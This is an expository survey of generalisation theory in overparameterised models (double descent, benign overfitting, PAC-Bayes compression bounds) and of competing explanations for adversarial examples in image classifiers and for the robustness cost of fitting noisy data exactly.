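For a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5, the coefficients (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit. Gradient descent starts at (0, 0), moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), which has length 2.24, compared with 5 for (5, 0).

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces this with a linear model in which every input is the target plus its own independent noise. The table shows approximate average squared errors for such a model with 100 training examples and a normally distributed target and noise terms, each with variance 1. The model uses least squares with fewer than 100 inputs and the minimum-norm solution with more.

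| Inputs | Error on new data | Best possible error with these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 95 | 0.26 | 0.010 |
| 105 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

Part of the improvement at the bottom of the table comes from the extra information that more inputs carry about the target. The last column removes that effect by showing how much worse the model does than it could with the same inputs, which is about 25 times worse at 95 inputs and only about 1.2 times worse at 1,000. Near 100 inputs, there is barely one way to fit the examples, and it often needs huge coefficients that cancel one another on the training data but not on new data. With 1,000 inputs, there are many ways to fit the examples, and the minimum-norm solution uses many small coefficients.

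The same spreading can make fitting noise nearly harmless, which researchers call benign overfitting. Suppose the target is one useful input plus noise, both with variance 1, and the model also receives 10,000 useless random inputs, each with variance 1/10,000. Given 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution fits all 100 targets exactly. It fits the noise in each example by giving the useless inputs small coefficients that match that example's random pattern. A new example has a different pattern, so these contributions almost cancel and add only about 0.01 to the squared error. The slightly wrong coefficient on the useful input adds another 0.01, for a total of about 1.02, of which 1 is unpredictable noise. A model with only the useful input would reach about 1.01, so fitting all the noise adds only about 0.01 to the error, at least on ordinary test data and without an adversary.

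Double descent and benign overfitting also occur outside neural networks. Wilson traces double descent to work by Opper and colleagues on simple learning models in 1989, and notes that Belkin and colleagues, who made it famous in 2019, also showed it in random forests, which average many decision trees. He cites Bartlett and colleagues' 2020 analysis of benign overfitting in linear regression. He also fits a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that predicts from the similarity between inputs, to CIFAR-10 with some of the labels wrong. The Gaussian process fits every wrong label, and its test accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong labels grows, as a network's does.

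Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar with a kernel method, which is linear regression on a large fixed set of transformed inputs. It fitted the MNIST training labels exactly and got only 1.2% of the test digits wrong. But they also showed that a small norm, or length, of the solution does not fully explain this, because preprocessing the images with a standard filter raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

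### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. In his view, the field relied on theories that penalise a model for everything it *could* fit, while older, less popular theories account for which fits it is biased towards.

He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. A hard restriction removes functions from the set of candidates, for instance by allowing only straight lines. A soft bias keeps them all and favours some. His running example is a polynomial of high degree, trained to minimise

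data misfit + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. If the data lie on a line, the model therefore returns very nearly a line. If they are pure noise, and the misfit term counts for enough, it uses the high powers and fits the noise. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one and with a quadratic, on data from three different functions and with 10 to 100 training points. The penalised polynomial was as good as or better than both throughout.

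Wilson argues that overparameterised networks also have a soft bias towards simple functions, and that a bound from the 1980s already covers this case. It applies to any countable list of candidates, even an infinite one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

- h is the classifier that training returned.
- R(h) is its true error, and R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples.
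- Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 when the loss counts mistakes.
- P(h) is a weight that somebody assigns to h before seeing the data. The weights of all candidates add up to at most 1.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The proof is the same as the one for uniform convergence, except that it divides the permitted failure probability δ among the candidates by weight, giving each candidate h the share P(h)δ. Equal weights give the earlier bound. With unequal weights, a classifier with a large weight gets a good guarantee however many other candidates there are. The bound still holds if the weights are badly chosen, but it is loose.

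A natural choice is to give more weight to classifiers that fit in a smaller file. If the compressed file has C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If somebody could compress the Inception network with 1.6 million parameters to 1,000 bytes, the added term would fall from 19.1 to 0.24, so the true error would be at most 24 percentage points above the compressed network's training error.

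The file size also distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all generally can't fit in a smaller file. That makes the added term at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels, as it should be.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend the idea from a single classifier to a probability distribution Q over classifiers. They limit the average error of classifiers drawn from Q and replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, a measure of how much information it takes to get from P to Q. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be specified less precisely, so the divergence is smaller.

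### The values these bounds reach

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the files small by training networks to be compressible. They let the weights vary only along a limited number of random directions, rounded the coordinates along those directions to a few learned values, and encoded the rounded coordinates efficiently. The table gives their upper bounds on the test error.

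| Dataset | Weights P fixed without data | Weights P fitted to part of the data | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

Wilson quotes the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight, but this reading is generous. To get that figure, Lotfi and colleagues first trained on part of the data to choose P, then used the rest to compute the bound. They point out that testing that first model on the remaining images gives a comparable guarantee, so the bound explains little beyond what a test set would show. The first column better measures what compression explains. Its 58.2% bound for CIFAR-10 is well below the error rate of random guessing, which no bound based on counting parameters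 achieves. It is still about four times the 14% test error of Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, though that was a different network.

For language models, the earliest such bounds were vacuous at a billion parameters and covered only compressed models that wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. It treated each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than each document, as a data point. This gave it far more data points and allowed much milder compression.

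A more basic objection is that a bound on a compressed network may not explain why the original works. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the weights on the random numbers leaves a simple classifier with a good bound. That bound does not explain why the full classifier works, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the full classifier. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that knowing a network can be compressed is itself informative about it.

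Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, are less satisfied with measures of this kind. They tested whether the measures stay stable under small changes to training that barely affect test error. The path norm, a popular measure of weight size, fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1 for the same network on small training sets from Fashion-MNIST when they switched to another common variant of gradient descent. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but its value was nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks make far more mistakes on CIFAR-10. They also report that the tightest compression bounds fail their tests.

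The measure that did best in their comparison is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It ranked the datasets correctly and stayed close to the actual errors. But the bound does not depend on how the network is trained, and because they compute it with a Gaussian process, it cannot reflect the features that a network learns from data. Wilson himself lists learning such features among the things that do set neural networks apart.

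### How training finds simple functions

The bounds apply once training has produced a compressible network that fits the data, but they do not explain why training produces one. Wilson suggests that, as networks grow, simple settings that fit the data occupy far more of the space of possible weights than settings that fit it but generalise badly. He cites 2022 experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones from ordinary training. On this view, gradient descent is a practical way to reach good solutions, but its own biases are not essential to generalisation. He grants that it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple functions.

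Simon and colleagues, who want a physics-like theory of training, accept the principle and cite Wilson for it. They agree that deep networks have an implicit bias towards simple functions, and they expect some account of learning as compression to hold. But they object that neither idea explains how a network's design, data and training rule produce this bias. They doubt a generic statement will be enough, and expect the answer to depend on particular properties of networks and natural data.

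The two positions differ mainly over how much the training process matters. The random-guessing experiments are good evidence that gradient descent is not the only source of the bias towards simple functions. But they don't show why simple functions are so common among the parameter settings that fit the training data. That presumably depends on the network's design and the data, as Simon and colleagues expect. Wilson has a strong case that generalisation in overparameterised models doesn't contradict established theory, but this falls short of predicting which networks will generalise and how well.

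### Average error and nearby mistakes

Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind would have the same limits as a test score, because it covers only R(h), the average error on data from the same source as the training data. A classifier with an average error of 1% could still misclassify a very slightly altered version of every image in the test set. These altered images might occur so rarely by chance that they would add almost nothing to the average.

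Nagarajan and Kolter's two spheres come close to this situation. The misclassified points lay only 0.1 away from the network's training points, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. A point that crosses to the other sphere really does change class, and the network wrongly keeps the old label, so these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. But the network made one such mistake next to every training point, even as its test error kept falling.

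## Why can an imperceptible change reverse a network's answer?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard image network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

Researchers accept results of this kind, but after more than ten years they still disagree about the cause. Five explanations have serious support. They overlap a good deal, and some describe the same failure at different levels.

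### How the examples came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, using an optimiser to keep the change small while lowering the loss for that label. This worked for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" by changing each pixel by an average of about 0.0065, on a scale from 0 to 1.

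Random changes do far less damage. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging 0.063 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how unstable AlexNet could be. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and these factors multiply. The factors for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This is only an upper limit on those layers' combined Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small product would have ruled them out.

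The same altered images often fool other networks too, which researchers call transfer. This means the weakness isn't specific to one set of weights or one sample of images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test digits just enough to fool one network. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of these digits, against 2.4% of digits altered by random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

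"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. That would explain why test sets miss adversarial examples, but not why two networks would have pockets in the same places.

### Small shifts that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, which is that deep networks may be fragile because they are too linear. Engineers build them from ReLUs and similar parts because nearly linear functions are easy to train. But in a linear model with thousands of inputs, a tiny shift in each input can add up to a large change in the output.

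If that is right, an attacker needs no long search. One step is enough:

altered image = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method, named by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the worst shift that changes no pixel by more than ε. For a network, it is a guess at the worst shift, and a good one only if the network is close to linear around x.

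They used this method to make their picture of a panda, now the standard illustration of the subject. Moving each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave the photograph. They used larger shifts on whole test sets. The shift of 0.25 on MNIST is visible, but a person can still read the digits.

| Model | Data | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
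|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (piecewise linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network (not linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An RBF network gives a high output only near certain stored points. It still made many mistakes, but with very low confidence, which fits the explanation. RBF networks are also poor classifiers, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the data.

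They also had evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in small, isolated pockets. When they moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, the wrong label held over a long, unbroken stretch. This would help explain why the same altered digit can fool different networks, if networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Among altered digits that fooled both the maxout network and the linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Among those that fooled both the maxout network and the RBF network, the two agreed only 54.3% of the time.

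A later measurement is evidence against the linear explanation, which predicts that an image and its altered version lie on the same linear piece of a ReLU network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along the line between the two images. It found that the images lay on different pieces, and that the line crossed more pieces in the attack direction than in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation, which may be too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recompute the slope after each, even though recomputing it would change nothing in a truly linear region.

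Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), attribute these reversals to the angle of the boundary between the classes. This can happen with only two inputs. Suppose the first, x₁, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second, x₂, varies by only about 0.0001 around zero. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 1,000x₂ will practically never make a mistake, because the second term contributes only about 0.1. Yet lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.001 reverses the answer for the positive class. The boundary is steeply tilted in a direction where the data hardly vary, so ordinary examples rarely reveal the problem.

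### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many adversarial changes alter real evidence about the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image, within a permitted limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible.

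Suppose a feature f is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images. Its usefulness, the average of f times the label, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can always flip f with a tiny change to the pixels, they can bring this average down to −1, so f is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears or a tail over such a pattern.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in real images. It has four steps:

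1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. File the altered image under "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, a network trained on this set should learn nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* using CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. Test accuracy was 62.0% when the new labels were random and 33.4% when every class took the label of the next class on the list. The second version is harder because the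 visible shapes are consistently paired with the wrong label, but the network still learned something from the invisible patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded almost identically to both. The altered images contain mainly the features that network uses. The table shows Crawford and colleagues' replication.

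| Training images | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was much more robust against small attacks, so robustness depends partly on the training data. But the rebuilt images gave almost no protection against the larger attacks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network had again found non-robust features, even in images that were supposed to lack them.

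They also show that some adversarial examples use no such features. They altered images to fool one network while a group of networks with the same design still gave the right label. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, test accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such examples exist.

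Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack moved the outputs of four other networks, compared with the typical difference between real images of the two classes. About half of the successful attacks with shifts of 1/255 moved those outputs by less than 5% of that difference, but only 0.1% of those with shifts of 8/255 did. Non-robust features therefore seem to account for most attacks of the usual size, while many of the smallest ones exploit quirks of a single network. This assumes that an attack that fails to transfer doesn't use a feature of the data, which would be wrong if only one network had learned a real pattern.

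### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Many researchers who study the inner workings of networks think that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's outputs. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more features in directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but normally only slightly, because few are active at once.

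An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 50 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but the small shifts are in features instead of pixels, and an attacker can repeat this at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy model that is trained to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The model stores more features when they are rarer in the data. Vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, but dipped where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

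The evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody can yet count its features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's outputs using a few entries from a large dictionary of features. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, which is hard to reconcile with the theory because that attack also works by changing every pixel at once. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

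Superposition also can't be necessary for this vulnerability. A linear classifier has no hidden layer where features could share neurons, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of altered digits.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this explanation with non-robust features. He used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong and the other 70 one-thirtieth as strong. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity he tested. With fewer features to store, the model needed less superposition. The result makes sense, but it is partly built into the design, because the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, which the strong features largely determine. At the rarest setting, the budget was roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. Real non-robust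 features may be harder for an attacker to overwhelm.

### Errors close to every point

The explanations so far concern what networks learn. Other results show that, for some kinds of data, if a classifier makes a few errors, almost every input must be close to one it gets wrong.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack still found points on the spheres that the network misclassified. The nearest such point was only 0.18 away from a typical point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

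The reason is that, in many dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies near any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is typically only about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and all its errors lie together in a cap around one pole. To cover 1% of the sphere, that cap must reach down to a height of about 0.104. Most points sit near height 0, so they are only about 0.1 from an error. Gilmer and colleagues use a known theorem that a cap is the best case and any other arrangement brings the errors closer on average. Their limit is roughly

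average distance to the nearest error ≤ z / √n

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate, 2.33 for 1%. To double the distance from 0.104, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to below two in a million. They measured 60 networks of three designs at several stages of training, and their distances were always close to this limit.

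In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues prove similar limits that hold for any shape of boundary between classes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the idea to noisy images. If random noise of size σ per pixel makes a classifier wrong 1% of the time, then at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 55σ, so the errors are very close by comparison.

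These theorems apply only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which computes squares, on unlimited data from the spheres. It learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

Real images, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the geometric result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The table of robust accuracies above supports this. On the spheres, the only way to gain much robustness is to make fewer ordinary errors. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the ordinary error from 5.9% to 12.2% but still raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%. Ordinary networks must therefore be far more fragile on real images than their error rate requires.

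### The size of the set a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is the cause, but they mean the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently classifies as, say, cats. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, and define it as every possible image to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9.

To sample it, they start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the network's probability for the class, reset any value that leaves that range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. For an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise, even though the network assigns a probability above 0.9 to "cat".

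Strictly speaking, this set has all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, because a small enough change to any pixel leaves the probability above 0.9. Salvatore and colleagues therefore estimate how many dimensions it occupies in effect, in two ways. The participation ratio looks at how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it equals

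(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2²/2 = 2 dimensions. The nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two closest neighbours. In many dimensions these distances are almost equal, so their ratio indicates the dimension. With a realistic number of samples, the estimate is too low for large dimensions, so it gives only a lower limit for networks.

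| Network | Dimensions of an image | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: natural images | Nearest neighbours: network | Nearest neighbours: natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 | at least 150 | 24 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | above 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Salvatore and colleagues got the same measurements for CLIP with "a photo of a bedroom" as with a string of random letters. They required a match score of 0.6, but real photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple description, so the set they measured leaves out most ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

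Their argument is that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space of images, so that any image lies close to it. They make this precise with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius, and the second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R. The 6 comes from the fact that the squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces that difference. In the other d directions, only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

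With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as between two random images. When d reaches 3,072, the first term vanishes. Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 for such ellipsoids. The formula gives about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball. Both values are far below 509, but an attack that shifts every pixel by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3. The toy model therefore reproduces the trend, but the set is still too far away for such an attack to reach.

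They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one to some of the most robust available. Networks with higher robust accuracy should have sets of lower dimension, and those sets should lie farther from random images. Both predictions held, with the squared distance falling from about 600 for the lowest dimensions towards zero for the highest. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In a few classes of the most robust networks, samples that started as pure noise turned into recognisable images of dogs, horses and deer.

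These results do not prove that high dimension causes fragility, because no experiment in the study reduced the dimension directly. Most of the robust networks had been trained to resist attacks, and that training might have moved the boundaries away from the images and reduced the dimension as a side effect.

The sampling method also links the measured dimension to the distance. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, since it varies equally in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a very small change, the search stops while the samples are still almost pure noise, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high measured dimension. Ordinary networks often give real photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, but robust ones typically give correctly classified photographs only 0.6 to 0.7. To reach the threshold of 0.9, the search in a robust network therefore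 has to go past the confidence of a typical photograph, which would itself increase the distance.

One of the 18 networks also fits the theory poorly. It resists attacks on 43.21% of test images, yet the participation ratios of its classes run from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can apparently become much more robust while its sets stay very large. Salvatore and colleagues may still be right that *full* robustness requires dimensions as low as those of natural images, but no one can test this on an existing network.

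### Do these changes influence people?

Experiments suggest that people are slightly susceptible to the changes that fool networks, although Salvatore and colleagues assume that they aren't. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed volunteers altered images for less than a tenth of a second and had them choose between two classes. The volunteers chose wrongly more often when the changes were of a kind that fools many networks. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure and asked people which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like, for instance, a cat. People chose the version altered to make a network answer "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

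These biases in forced choices are small, much smaller than the drop from 94.78% to 0%, but they make it less likely that every adversarial change is meaningless to people. People may also register some of the patterns that networks rely on, but give them very little weight.

### What would separate the explanations

Some of these explanations are compatible. In the earlier regression example with 10,000 weak signals, each input is a useful but non-robust feature and the model is linear, so the non-robust-feature and linearity explanations both apply to the same failure. Superposition could be how a network stores such features. Fitting noisy training labels exactly may add fragile spots, whichever of the other explanations holds.

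These explanations imply different fixes. If non-robust features were the whole cause, a network that didn't use them would be safe, but attacks that don't transfer between networks suggest that it would still have weaknesses of its own. The geometric account implies that robustness should improve only as ordinary errors become rarer, but results from adversarial training on real images contradict this. The linear account predicts that an attack taking one large step should work as well as one taking many small steps, but it doesn't.

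Superposition and dimension still need a direct test on real networks. Researchers would have to reduce one of them without training on attacked images, keep ordinary accuracy about the same, and then attack the network. If it were still just as fragile, the quantity they reduced would be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

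## Can a model fit its training data exactly and still be stable?

A model can fit its training data exactly and still be stable if a smooth function produced the labels without noise, because that function is a stable exact fit. It can also do so if the training inputs lie far apart and the model is large enough. But when inputs that lie close together have noisy labels, the fitted function has to change sharply between them to pass through every point. Even where a stable exact fit exists, gradient descent may find an unstable one.

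### Noisy points within an attacker's reach

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that each label is f\*(x) plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Here f\* is the true function, and x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, spread fairly evenly over that range. A number β describes how smooth f\* is. With β = 1 its slope is bounded, and with β = 2 its slope changes at a bounded rate. They judge a fitted function f̂ by its adversarial risk:

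average over new x of the largest (f̂(x′) − f\*(x))² among all x′ within distance r of x

With r = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. The minimax rate is how fast the error of the best possible method falls with the number of examples n, on the hardest f\* of the given smoothness. For ordinary error it is

n^(−2β/(2β + d))

With one input and β = 1, a hundred times as much data therefore divides the error by about 22. Chhor and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods that fit every label exactly can reach the same rate. One simple way to do this is to start with a good smooth estimate of f\* and replace its value at each training input with the observed label. A new input almost never coincides with a training input, so these replacements add nothing to the average error.

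An attacker, however, can move a new input onto one of the jumps. At a training input, the fitted function equals the true value plus that example's noise, so the attacker only needs a noisy training point nearby. Suppose the input is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise is normal with σ = 1, and r = 0.01. The attacker can then reach every training point within 0.01 of the new input, an interval of width 0.02. The table ignores the small change in f\* over that distance.

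| Training points | Points within reach | Largest noise among them (median) | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.6 | 12.8 |

All exact fits take the same values at the training inputs, so every exact fit has at least these errors, however it behaves between the points. If f\* stays between −1 and 1, a model that always outputs 0 does better, with a squared error of at most 1.

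Peng and Yang prove the general result. For β of at least 1, the best achievable rate under attack is r² + n^(−2β/(2β + d)), where r² appears because f\* can change over the distance r. Fitting the data exactly adds another term, the expected largest squared noise among the training points within r of x, averaged over x. Its size depends on nr^d, roughly the number of training points within r of x. When nr^d is far below 1, the extra term is about nr^d, since the attacker seldom finds any point to use. When nr^d is well above log n, the term grows like log(nr^d), so more data makes the model worse under attack, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

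Stopping slightly short of an exact fit doesn't help, because the same rates hold if the model only comes within a fixed multiple of σ of every label. To avoid the extra term for attacks of any size, the permitted gap has to grow like the square root of log n, as the largest noise in the dataset does.

In simulations, Peng and Yang fitted 80 noisy points from the curve x³ − x, with x between −2 and 2. The table shows median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

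| Method | Fits every label | Error without attack | Error with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weight at each training point | Yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The two local polynomials have nearly equal errors without an attack, but under attack the exact fit's error is about five times as large. The network's results varied widely between repetitions, so its row is less reliable. On another curve, with r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the ordinary local polynomial's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact version's from 1.233 to 2.246.

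### Benign overfitting under attack

Peng and Yang's result covers every method that fits the data exactly, but it works best with few inputs. With many inputs, even benign overfitting can hide a severe weakness. In the earlier example with one useful input, 10,000 useless ones and 100 noisy examples, fitting all the noise barely raised the ordinary error. But to match 100 noise values of typical size 1, the coefficients on the useless inputs must have a Euclidean length of about 10, while the true coefficients have length 1.

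An attacker who moves the inputs by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, about 7% of a typical input's length, can therefore move the prediction by 1. This raises the average squared gap between the prediction and the true function from 0.02 to about 1.3. The vector of useless coefficients also gets longer in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. If the number of useless inputs grows faster than the number of examples, the average squared gap shrinks towards zero without an attack but grows without limit under attack.

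The result for linear models mentioned earlier, from Hao and Zhang's *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, follows this pattern. They also prove a version for very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training, which makes them behave almost like linear models. Their theorem requires enough noise in the labels. Without noise, the true coefficients fit the data exactly, so the minimum-norm solution has a norm no larger than theirs and is at least as stable.

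A ridge penalty fixes the example above. Adding 10 times the squared length of the coefficients to the sum of squared errors reduces the length from about 10 to about 1.3 and hardly changes the ordinary error, though the model no longer fits the labels exactly. This works because the useful input varies far more than any useless one. Hao and Zhang show that the penalty can fail when the variances of the inputs and the true coefficients both decrease slowly. Under their conditions, any ridge penalty either makes the ordinary error many times larger than that of the exact fit or fails to stop the error under attack from exploding.

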